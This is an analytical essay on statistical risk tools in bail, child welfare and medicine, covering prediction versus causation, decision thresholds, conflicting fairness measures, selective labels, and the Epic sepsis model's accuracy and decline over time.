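A model may predict the right outcome without showing which action to take. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain this with two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is. But deciding whether to pay for a rain dance requires knowing whether rain dances cause rain, which even a perfect forecast would not show.

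Their equation covers both. If X is the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, then:

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X)

A decision's value has two parts. The first is its direct value, which depends on the outcome, as an umbrella's value depends on whether it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction. The second is how much the decision changes the outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome matters, and estimating it requires evidence about cause and effect. The second part is zero for an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. The first is zero for a rain dance, which is useful only if it brings rain. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy decisions resemble the umbrella decision, and that economists had neglected them.

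Their medical example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so patients who die soon after the operation suffer the pain of it and gain little. This means the operation helps the patients at highest risk of death least. The researchers took 98,090 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, who had a joint replaced in 2010. They trained a model on two-thirds of them to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. About 4% of all patients died in the period studied, compared with 24% of the tenth whom the model ranked as riskiest.

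Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that giving the riskiest tenth's operations to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues object that about four people would lose an operation because of a wrong prediction for each futile one avoided. That objection leaves out the patients who would get those operations instead, and who also have painful joints. Their stronger objection is that the model predicts who will live long enough to benefit, but patients also differ in how much they would benefit and how much risk they are willing to take. Kleinberg and colleagues did find that visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and injections varied little with predicted risk, which is some evidence that the riskiest patients were not also in the most pain. But how much care people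 use is an imperfect sign of how much they need, as the hospital study later showed.

The second term is much harder to ignore in child welfare. The Allegheny tool helps a county in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate. As Wang and colleagues point out, a child may score high because of abuse or because the family is poor, and the model can't distinguish the two. An investigation may protect an abused child, but a child whose family is poor needs money or housing, and an investigation may only frighten the parents.

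Suppose a visit from a social worker would lower one family's risk of losing a child to foster care from 40% to 38%, and another's from 20% to 10%. Visiting 100 families like the first would prevent two removals, and visiting 100 like the second would prevent ten. An agency that visited the highest-risk families first would therefore start with the wrong ones. The hospital programme rested on a similar assumption, that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Changing the model's target from cost to illness made it better at finding need, but did not test that assumption.

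Recht notes that Meehl framed his questions as predictions about actions, for example whether a depressed patient will improve if given shock therapy. Choosing a treatment also requires predicting what will happen without it, and past cases can be misleading about that. Wang and colleagues describe a model that rated patients with asthma as less likely than others to return to hospital. They were less likely to return because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care might have denied asthma patients the treatment that kept them well.

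Wang and colleagues conclude that, in every problem they know of, finding the best intervention requires causal evidence. That is probably right if "best" means the best of everything an institution could do, since a court could send reminders as well as detain people. But it is too strict as a test of whether a prediction is useful. A surgeon choosing between patients for one operation is better off knowing who is likely to be alive in a year. Kleinberg and colleagues' claim looks weakest for another of their examples, programmes that target the young people at highest risk. Those people may be the hardest to help, and only a trial or a careful comparison can show whether they are.

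### Where to set the threshold

Even if a model predicts the right outcome and is perfectly calibrated, someone still has to choose the threshold for acting on its predictions, and that choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

Let F be the cost of acting when there was no need, and N the cost of missing a case that needed action. For a person whose risk is p:

- acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the action is needless with probability 1 − p;
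- not acting has an expected cost of p × N.

Acting is the cheaper choice when p × N is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + N)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless action, the threshold for acting is a risk of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applying his ratio to detention would mean detaining only people whose risk is above about 91%.

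The formula assumes that acting in time prevents the whole harm. If a treatment prevents only half of it, N is half as large, and in the first example the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%. The threshold therefore depends on evidence about the treatment's effects as well as on values. It also changes when places are limited, because the harm of a needless action then includes the place that somebody else loses. The hospital programme, for example, selected the top 3% because it could not take everyone who might benefit.

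An accuracy study can estimate how many people a court would detain at a threshold of 10% and at 50%, and how many of them would have offended. But it cannot set the threshold, because it cannot show how many weeks in jail for a harmless person are worth preventing one burglary. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative for this reason, and ask whether violent crimes should have a lower threshold than others. A vendor that labels everyone above 35% "high risk" has in effect proposed a threshold, and a court that uses the label may adopt that threshold without noticing.

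### Why one score cannot be fair in every way

Mistakes also affect some groups more than others. People commonly expect a score to meet two standards. The first, which statisticians call equal predictive value, is that a high-risk flag should be right equally often in every group. The second is that people who would not have reoffended should be wrongly flagged at the same rate in every group, and people who would have reoffended should be missed at the same rate in every group.

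If the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot do both. In the example below, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 500 people in A and 200 in B will reoffend. Each score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group.

| Score and group | Reoffenders flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of non-reoffenders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score, group A | 300 | 200 | 60% | 40% |
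| First score, group B | 120 | 80 | 60% | 10% |
| Second score, group A | 300 | 100 | 75% | 20% |
| Second score, group B | 120 | 160 | 43% | 20% |

With the first score, flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. With the second, harmless people in both groups have the same 20% chance of being flagged, but a flag is correct three times in four in group A and less than half the time in group B. These differences arise because group B has fewer reoffenders and more harmless people who can be flagged by mistake.

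Catching a different share of reoffenders in each group does not solve the problem, because the share missed then differs too. Apart from trivial cases, such as a score that never flags anyone, the conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the predictions are perfect. Better prediction reduces the conflict because fewer flags are wrong.

The best-known dispute over COMPAS was about how to measure fairness. Journalists showed that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Its defenders replied that a given score was about equally predictive for both groups. As Wang and colleagues say, a developer that puts equal predictive value first cannot avoid the disparity the journalists found. They add that the measures reflect different moral ideas of fairness, so declaring one of them correct cannot settle the dispute.

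If policing exaggerates the difference between two groups' rearrest rates, part of the conflict between fairness measures comes from the data, and a score with equal predictive value for rearrest in both groups may not have equal predictive value for crime. The hospital model's scores had similar predictive value across groups for cost, but not for illness.

### The case against optimising predictions

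Wang and colleagues criticise a whole class of systems, which they call "predictive optimization". These systems use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight in detail.

Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to using predictive models to make decisions about people. What a model predicts may differ from what the decision is for, and a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The people a model is used on may differ from those in its data. Social outcomes are hard to predict. Technical fixes cannot remove unequal performance between groups. People may be unable to contest a decision, like the roughly 30,000 Dutch parents whom the authorities wrongly accused of welfare fraud. People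 also change their behaviour to improve their scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify each one.

"Against Predictive Optimization" reports some evidence for every objection in all eight systems, but the evidence is uneven. For COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, most of it comes from earlier research on the system itself. For Velogica, a life-insurance score, all of it is partial or circumstantial, meaning it comes from similar systems or from the paper's own analysis. The paper attributes this to secretive developers and a lack of research, which is fair, but the uneven evidence still weakens the claim that the flaws are universal.

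Their alternative is often a simpler rule. They imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of accident risk. Teenagers from wealthy neighbourhoods get licences more easily, families cannot plan because they don't know when a child will qualify, and those the state refuses cannot find out why. An age limit is cruder, but everyone understands it. For the same reason, they prefer the broad categories that American authorities used for early COVID-19 vaccines. Health workers went near the front partly because they faced more risk and partly because people felt they had earned it, a reason that a model of mortality would have ignored. An age limit is still a mechanical rule in Meehl's sense, so their argument is about how to make rules and gives little support to leaving each case to an expert's judgment.

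Experts use proxies too. A judge who thinks a defendant looks dangerous has also learned mostly from people the police caught, and a doctor may judge need by how often a patient comes in. Nobody has written these proxies down, so nobody can test them as Obermeyer and colleagues tested cost as a proxy. Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased, say that people who rely on it have no duty to state their goals, and grant that a formal model makes discrimination easier to see. But a model repeats its mistake everywhere it is used, whereas doctors' proxies differ from one another. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools like the hospital's to about 200 million Americans a year.

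Several of the seven objections apply to anyone who has to decide without knowing the future. Crime is hard for both judges and models to predict. A judge also needs a threshold, even an unspoken one, and the arithmetic of the two groups is the same whether a judge or a model does the flagging. People adapt to any known criterion, as teachers do when they teach to the test. If a court drops a score because its error rates are unequal and goes back to unaided judges, this does not make the error rates equal, and the court may only have stopped measuring them.

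Other objections apply more strongly to models than to people. A model needs a recorded outcome to predict, and training improves its performance on that outcome alone, whereas a judge can also consider deterrence or retribution. A score also usually leads to a fixed response. A social worker who finds a child in a cold house can get the heating back on, but a score can only move the family up or down the list for investigation. How hard a decision is to contest depends on the model. Few patients could challenge a model with 3,305 variables, like the one in the joint-replacement study, but anyone could check a short points score by hand.

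The demand that developers justify their systems is therefore reasonable when it concerns the target a system predicts and the effect of acting on its predictions. Developers chose the target, and checking it need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the cost problem, reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to show which of three targets was least biased. The demand is harder to defend for flaws that existing decision-makers share, unless those decision-makers have to justify themselves too. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would leave its flaws in place or cause other serious harm. One alternative they suggest for allocating scarce places is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, since nobody can rank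 the qualified applicants accurately, but they doubt that a lottery would suit bail.

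## Comparing a model with decision-makers when some outcomes are never seen

The third premise is that a model beats the people it would replace, on the cases it will face. For bail, a researcher can't test this just by counting how often the judges and the model were right in old cases, because only one of the two mistakes a judge can make is recorded. The court records when a released defendant misses a court date, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have turned up if released.

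### Why a simple accuracy contest misleads

The records contain outcomes only for people who received one of the possible decisions, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. Lenders have the same problem, since they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Burgess had it too, because he could test his parole score only on men the state had released.

Jailed defendants may be more likely to reoffend than released defendants with the same record, because judges can see things that the record leaves out. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge jails 50 of them after noticing something in the courtroom, such as a gang tattoo. Of the 50 released, 10 commit another crime, while 30 of the 50 jailed would have done so if released. A researcher who applies the released group's rate of 20% to everyone will conclude that the judge jailed people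 who were no more dangerous than the rest, even though they were three times as likely to reoffend.

Some researchers openly take this shortcut. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of a sentencing tool in Virginia. It estimated that if judges had always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have increased slightly. If the judges knew something about the people they imprisoned that the tool did not take into account, the true increase in reoffending would have been larger.

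*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a further complication with bail. A judge often sets an amount that the defendant must pay to be released, so which outcomes are missing depends partly on who can pay. A low-risk defendant with no savings may stay in jail while a riskier one whose family helps pay goes home.

A judge may also have aims that the model ignores, which economists call omitted payoffs. When sentencing, a judge normally considers what punishment the crime deserves and whether it will deter others, as well as the risk of another crime. Suppose a judge releases a risky defendant because the defendant is the sole carer for three children. A comparison based on reoffending would count this as a bad prediction, but the judge may have estimated the risk correctly and accepted it. Judges also differ in whether they are more concerned about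 releasing someone who reoffends or detaining someone who would not have, so a strict judge and a lenient one can make the same predictions and release very different numbers of people. Any fair comparison has to hold the release rate constant, since a judge who released nobody would have no missed court dates.

Laboratory experiments avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers choose cases with known outcomes, give people and models the same facts, and pay the people for accurate predictions. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that laypeople predicted reoffending about as accurately as statistical algorithms, which cast doubt on whether courts gained anything from tools like COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. But the algorithms were more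 accurate than people in three other datasets, and their advantage was larger when participants weren't told after each prediction whether they had been right. Judges don't get that feedback either. The original result seems to be real, but it came from conditions that helped the human participants.

Even the later version probably made the task easier for participants than it is for judges. Participants saw only a few relevant facts, laid out the same way each time, while a judge has to deal with police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner. And since the participants weren't judges, the experiments can't settle whether a court should trust a model over its judges. Comparisons with doctors on written cases have a similar weakness.

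### Using lenient judges to supply the missing outcomes

Some courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, which is close to random, and some judges release many more people than others. Researchers can therefore compare a model with the strict judges by using the outcomes of people the lenient judges released.

1. The court assigns 100 cases at random to lenient judges and another 100 to strict judges, so the two sets of defendants are alike on average.
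2. The lenient judges release 90 people, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judges release 80, of whom 15 miss court.
3. The researcher uses the model to rank the lenient judges' 90 released defendants by risk, and treats the 10 riskiest as if they had gone to jail. That leaves 80 people, the same number as the strict judges released.
4. The researcher counts how many of those 80 missed court. All of them really were released, so the records give the answer for every one. Suppose that 6 of the 10 riskiest missed court. Then 12 of the remaining 80 did.

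| Who decides | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judges | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judges, then the model | 80 | 12 |

At the same release rate, the model's choices result in 12 missed court dates and the strict judges' choices result in 15. The strict judges avoided three missed dates by jailing ten more people than the lenient judges did. Choosing ten of the 90 at random would have avoided two on average, and the model's choices avoided six.

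With this method, called contraction, nobody has to guess how a jailed person would have behaved. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes it as a heuristic and notes that other researchers have since extended it to immigration detention decisions. "Heuristic" seems fair, because the ten people the lenient judges jailed stay in jail throughout, so the method compares strict judges with a model that starts from lenient judges' decisions. If the lenient judges identified those ten as dangerous because of something they saw in court, the model gets the benefit. Contraction also can't show what would happen if a court released people whom even its most lenient judges jailed.

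For those people, researchers can at least work out limits. In the example, out of every 100 defendants, the lenient judges released 18 people who missed court and jailed ten. Anywhere from none to all of those ten would have missed court, so the total would be between 18 and 28 if the judges released everyone. The strict judges' defendants are similar on average to the lenient judges' defendants, and 15 of those they released missed court. Between 3 and 13 of the 20 people they jailed would therefore have missed court, or 15% to 65%. This range is wide, but without the comparison between judges it would be 0% to 100%.

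A single number requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives similar limits for judges who may know more than the record contains. It derives exact answers only if two more conditions hold. Every type of defendant must have some chance of release, and among people with the same record, release must be unrelated to how they would behave. The second condition does not hold for the judge who noticed the tattoos.

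### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the differences between lenient and strict judges to study bail in New York City. They trained a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Bail suited the comparison because, under the law, judges were supposed to consider how a defendant was likely to behave if released, not what punishment the charge deserved. This made it less likely that judges were pursuing goals the model left out. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried several assumptions about how much those judges had known about them.

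In the simulations, following the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could do either while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, not offenses such as robbery.

The study also found that judges had the most trouble with high-risk defendants, releasing the very riskiest nearly as often as people with a clearly lower risk. Strict judges jailed more people than lenient ones, but the extra people came from all levels of risk instead of the highest. Many of the judges' mistakes were related to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

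This fits older research on how judges use information. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule that used only two facts best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants, although judges commonly say they consider many. A model that gives the charge only as much weight as past cases justify could therefore do better than such a judge without any information the judge lacks.

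Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, reanalysed the New York data because he thought the earlier comparison assumed too much by pooling the judges. Pooling makes sense only if all the judges have the same preferences and learn equally useful information in court. He examined each judge separately and asked whether any preferences, combined with any private information, could make that judge's decisions reasonable.

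Suppose a judge releases a group of defendants who have often missed court before, and half of them miss it again. The same judge jails a group with clean records, although lenient judges' results show that at most 30% of that group would have missed court. If the judge cares only about missed court dates and the harm of jailing people, no single risk threshold for jailing can explain both decisions. It would have to be at least 50% to release everyone in the first group and at most 30% to jail everyone in the second. The judge's private knowledge of the defendants can't explain the decisions either, because half of the first group missed court regardless of what the judge saw in them.

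Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report this test for the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013. Each judge had heard at least 5,000 cases, but the recorded facts allowed 134,062 combinations with about four cases in each, too few to compare people with identical records. The researchers instead sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk. At least 20% of the judges (five of the 25) made systematic mistakes. The judges treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike.

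The figure is a minimum, because judges can make mistakes that this test does not detect. It also depends on which preferences the researchers allowed judges to have. They tried several versions, in which judges could be more lenient or more severe depending on a defendant's race, age or type of charge, but they did not allow for every possible reason. If married defendants missed court more often and judges also had good reasons to keep them with their families, the test could count deliberate leniency as a prediction error. Some restriction is unavoidable, because no decision could be called a mistake if every possible preference were allowed.

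Rambachan then simulated replacing the judges who made these mistakes with a model. When the model took over only their decisions about defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, the results were never worse than the judges' own and in some cases were up to 20% better. He measured results by a weighted average of missed court dates and jailing, in the worst case that the unseen outcomes allow. When the model took over all of these judges' decisions, the results depended on how much weight he gave to each harm, and with some weights they were up to 25% worse. This is probably because the record is most informative about people at the extremes, while what a judge learns in court can matter more for people in the middle. The worst-case assumption also counts against any rule that releases people whom judges had jailed, so the true loss could be smaller.

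This is good evidence that a model could correct some judges on some cases, but much weaker evidence for replacing all judges. It also predates New York's substantial changes to its bail law in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig do not claim that their results hold for decisions made since.

### Testing for heart attacks

Emergency doctors also create selective labels when they decide which patients to test for a heart attack, because untested patients have no test result. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained a model to predict which patients were having a heart attack and looked for cases where doctors' testing decisions did not follow the predicted risk.

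The study found that doctors made mistakes in both directions. They tested many patients whose predicted risk was low and who gained nothing from the test. They also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom went on to have serious heart problems or die. Medicine has an advantage over bail here, because an untested patient goes home and a missed heart attack may later appear in the records, whereas no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

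Finding both kinds of mistake also makes omitted payoffs a less convincing explanation. Hospitals that earn money from tests, or doctors who fear lawsuits, might test too many people, but neither motive explains why doctors would fail to test the patients most likely to need it. Some of those patients may still have been too frail for treatment or have refused it, with no record of either. As with bail, the finding is clearer support for using a model to change which patients doctors test than for letting a model decide alone.

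### A trial of a score that courts use

The New York results come from simulations, so the model did not affect any real decisions. The first randomised trial of a risk score in real court cases gave a much less encouraging result. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known scores in American courts, which adds up points for nine facts about a defendant. Its designers appear to have taken the points from a logistic regression and rounded them to whole numbers to make them easy to add.

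In the trial, chance determined whether the judge saw the score. This avoids the problem of selective labels without relying on lenient judges. Suppose judges release 600 people who stay out of trouble in 1,000 cases without the score, and 620 in another 1,000 cases with it. Nobody knows how many harmless people the judges held in either group. But because chance formed the groups, each should contain about the same number of harmless people, so the judges with the score must have held about 20 fewer of them.

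Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise two analyses of the 1,891 cases, by teams led by Kosuke Imai (2023) and Eli Ben-Michael (2025). Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. Their rates of both kinds of mistake about reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see the score, and this was true across gender and race.

The trial was large enough to make this result informative, but it can't rule out a small benefit. The main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of cases. If the cases split evenly between the groups, chance could produce a gap of about four percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a true improvement of two or three points. An improvement of about a quarter, as in the New York simulation, would have been around seven points and would probably have shown up.

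Ben-Michael's team also compared the judges with the score alone. The judges in this trial could release a defendant on a signature or demand a small or large cash bail. The score's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions, and they more often recommended cash bail for people who would not have reoffended. The finding that formulas match or beat experts therefore did not hold for this widely used score in a real court.

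Some of that harshness may come from the threshold, which a court could change to demand cash from fewer people while keeping the score. Comparisons at the same release rate remove this difference, and they can favour the algorithm. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, 90% of bail judges who could overrule an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. But a court that adopts a tool usually adopts its recommended thresholds too, so the trial tested something closer to what defendants would experience.

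### Research models and the tools in use

The New York simulation and the PSA trial have conflicting results partly because they tested different things. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a new model on the city's own cases and assumed that courts would always follow it. The trial tested a nine-item score as advice that judges could ignore. Kleinberg's team compared this kind of research to drug testing, in which researchers compare a new drug with current practice before running a larger trial of what happens to patients. By that analogy, their simulation belongs to the earlier stage and the PSA trial to the later one.

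Most courts that use a risk tool use one closer to the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for this purpose, at Pennsylvania's parole board. COMPAS, despite its reputation as artificial intelligence, seems to behave much like a weighted sum. A systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

The results for sentencing tools varied more. In studies with more than 500 people, AUCs ranged from 0.57, not much better than guessing, to 0.75. Very few of these studies reported calibration, so a court often cannot tell whether the predicted risks match actual reoffending rates.

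An AUC also can't show whether a tool beats the judges. Judges make decisions rather than giving each defendant a numerical risk, so they usually have no AUC to compare with the tool's. Researchers can calculate an AUC only for people whose outcomes are known, so the selective labels problem applies here too. If judges have already jailed most of the obviously dangerous defendants, the people left are harder to tell apart, so a modest AUC may understate how well a tool would rank everyone who comes before the court.

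Courts that replace their checklists with better models may not get the simulated gains. Studies that compare machine learning with older methods for predicting crime have had mixed results, perhaps because a defendant's file contains only a few useful facts, such as age, criminal history and pending charges. Machine learning helps most with images, sound and text, where there are many more patterns to find. Much of the gain in New York may have come from applying one ranking consistently, which a checklist could also do if judges followed it.

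Before adopting a tool, a court could compare it with its judges on the court's own past cases. It would need judges who differ in leniency, cases assigned to them more or less at random, and enough past decisions to compare the tool with the judges at the same release rate. A small county with two judges is unlikely to have all of these, and would do better to withhold the score from the judges in some cases, chosen at random, and see whether having the score makes a difference.

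## Whether measured accuracy lasts once a model is in use

A court that tests a score on its past cases finds out how well the score would have worked on those cases. Recht's argument for statistical rules assumes that future cases will resemble them. There are four main reasons why they may not:

- An institution uses the model in a new place, on people who differ from those in its data.
- Diseases, treatments, crimes or populations change over time.
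- Staff change what they record, or when they record it, so the same entry in a file no longer means the same thing.
- People act on the predictions, and this changes the outcomes.

A hospital that sees a model's accuracy fall needs to know why. Retraining the model on recent data can help if the patients or the records have changed, but it can hide harm if the predictions have changed the outcomes.

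### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection damages the organs. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

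Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Patients had sepsis in only 12% of the stays with alerts, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they ignored repeat alerts.

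Much of the gap between 0.83 and 0.63 probably came from differences between the two tests rather than a decline in accuracy. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, on those differences. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

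The timing matters because the original model used antibiotics as an input. A patient already on antibiotics is more likely to have sepsis, but the doctor who prescribed them doesn't need an alert. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 inpatients, which found that the model looked accurate partly because it used information recorded after doctors suspected sepsis.

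The model's accuracy also varied from place to place. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. This may be because very ill patients have abnormal signs for many reasons besides sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a meta-analysis that found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had given. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

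That reply is fair, because Epic released a very different version in November 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, it predicts a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version was more accurate at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It did almost as well when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to look for sepsis).

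Even so, the new version gives many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold might miss many more cases than it expected. The AUCs also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was ready, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

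The new version's results may also be slightly inflated. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Staff saw only the new version's alerts, so any such effect would favour it over the old version. Wong and colleagues respond that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large distortion unlikely. All four sites had tuned the model, so their results may not apply to a hospital that installs it untuned. The study also did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

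### How models age

The two versions of the sepsis model show differences between places and between methods more clearly than they show the effects of ageing. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied ageing directly. They trained four common types of model on a year of data from each of 32 datasets, then measured the models' errors at randomly chosen later dates. They chose datasets without sudden changes, and models that predicted well at the start. Accuracy declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of model type and dataset.

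Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year before its errors began to grow, while a simple weighted sum trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In other cases the typical error remained small but the largest errors grew, so a hospital that checked only the average error would miss the problem.

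The 91% figure measures how often accuracy fell, not how far. Of the 32 datasets behind it, 26 covered flight delays or share prices, four covered delays in hospital appointments and two covered weather. None involved diagnosis. Human bodies probably change more slowly than the stock market, although treatments and hospital routines can change suddenly.

Some medical models have remained accurate in later tests. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025), Valan, Prakash and colleagues found that Duke University's Sepsis Watch had AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960 at four community sites. A model that predicts death after surgery lost only a little accuracy on new patients, according to *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*. These results make it hard to assume either that a particular model will lose accuracy or that it will stay accurate.

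A change in record-keeping can make a model less accurate even if the patients stay the same. Suppose doctors order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis. A model may learn to treat the order itself as a warning sign. If the hospital then starts testing everyone on arrival, healthy patients will have the same order in their records and the model will raise more false alarms. New equipment can have a similar effect on models that read images, which is why *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* recommends monitoring changes in devices and in how staff use them.

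### When a prediction changes the outcome

If doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model expects to do badly, those patients may do badly because of the prediction. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for advanced cancer. With invented numbers, it works like this:

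1. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all 200 of its patients. Of the 100 with slow-growing tumours, 60 are alive after six months. Of the 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 are.
2. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longer. It adopts a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and stops treating the patients with fast-growing tumours.
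3. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. Without it, only 20 of those 100 patients survive for six months. Nothing changes for the other 100.

The new policy has caused 20 more deaths, yet the model's AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Measured accuracy can also fall while deaths are prevented, if doctors give extra treatment to high-risk patients. Suppose a model flags 100 of 200 patients who have an infection. Without alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would die. If staff treat the flagged patients early and only 10 of them die, the alerts have prevented 30 deaths, but both groups now have the same death rate, so the model appears no better than chance.

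| How the hospital uses the model | Deaths before | Deaths after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds radiotherapy from patients with a poor outlook | 100 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Treats high-risk patients early | 50 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A hospital that judged these models by AUC alone would keep the harmful one and withdraw the one that saved lives.

Checking calibration gives more warning. The cancer model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was well calibrated before a hospital used it to change treatment, and remains so afterwards, the changes made no difference to outcomes, so the model was no use for choosing treatment. But if the cancer hospital retrained its model on the new records, it would predict 20% survival. The model would then look perfectly calibrated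 again, while patients who could benefit from radiotherapy would still go without it.

The proofs cover a simple case, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no fact. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects. They do not show how often this happens in real hospitals. The worry is still realistic, because doctors already use a score for one type of lung cancer to avoid treating patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

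They also suggest that a low AUC like the one at Michigan could mean a model is helping patients. But this probably doesn't explain much of the sepsis model's poor record. When Wong and colleagues ran the old version in the background, where its scores could not affect anyone's care, its AUC at the worst site was still only 0.65.

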